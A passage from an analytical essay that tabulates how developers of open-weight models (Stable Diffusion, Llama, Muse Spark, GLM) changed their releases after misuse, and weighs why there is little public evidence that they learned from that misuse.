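| Stable Diffusion 2.0, November 2022 | Sexual images of real people | Strict filter on training data | Risk of abuse images; public pressure | Probably learned from misuse |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, December 2022 | The same | Looser filter | Users' complaints | Learned from customers, partly undoing the earlier change |
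| Stability's commitments and policies, 2024–25 | Abuse images made with version 1.5 | Promises on training data; wider ban on sexual content | Child safety | Possible, but law and outside pressure also explain it |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Leak of the first LLaMA | Much wider access; chat versions with refusals | Benefits of openness | Not shown |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, 2024–25 | Reported Chinese military use | No matching change | None | No |
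| Muse Spark kept closed, April 2026 | Various misuse of Llama | Weights withheld | None in the launch summary | Caution after tests, or competition |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | The same | Weights published with extra safety training | Wide access; the nature of open weights | Not shown |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Forum discussion of GLM-5.2 | Delay of eleven days; partners first; more safeguards | The new model's hacking ability | Caution after tests |
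| Z.ai's next release | Stripped copies of GLM-5.3 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Too early |

Only one of the nine decisions probably meets the standard, and the developer loosened that change within two weeks. The sample is small and covers three companies whose releases were unusually prominent. A developer of a minor model may have done better without publicizing it.

### Why there is so little evidence

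The simplest explanation is that developers seldom hear about misuse of open weights in enough detail to learn from it. Meta's engineers can learn almost nothing about what to change from a news story that fraudsters used some version of Llama. They would need the prompts, the derivative model and some idea of whether the original model could have done the same job. The Stable Diffusion case fits this explanation well, because anyone could see the pictures and work out which part of the training data had made them possible. Hacking and fraud leave developers much less evidence about what to change.

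A second possibility is that developers learn from misuse but don't publish what they learn. Many of the resulting changes would be to things outsiders never see, such as lists of test prompts or rules for discarding training documents. Lawyers may also prefer silence, since a company that says misuse of its last model shaped the new one admits that it knew about the misuse. The strongest reaction, deciding not to release a model, may also leave no public trace.

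This explanation is plausible but a little too convenient. Developers do publish their reasons when it suits them. Stability told users within two weeks it had listened to them about version 2.0, and Meta published a long essay on why it was returning to open weights. A developer could use one sentence in a model card to say what it had changed because of reported abuse, without revealing any secrets.

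The third explanation is that companies usually make these decisions for commercial reasons. Meta opened its models when it wanted developers to build on them, closed them while it was trying to catch up with rivals, and opened an older one again when it had a better one to sell. Z.ai's delay lasted less than two weeks in a market where rivals release models every month. Companies can act this way in good faith, and commercial and safety reasons often support the same decision. Keeping the strongest model hosted protects both the public and the company's income, so we can't tell which Meta cared about more from its decision to open Muse Spark and not Muse Wonder.

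Cases where the two reasons conflict are more informative. If a developer gives up users or income because people abused its last model, commercial motives are a poor explanation for the change. Stability made such a change with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and partly reversed it with 2.1.
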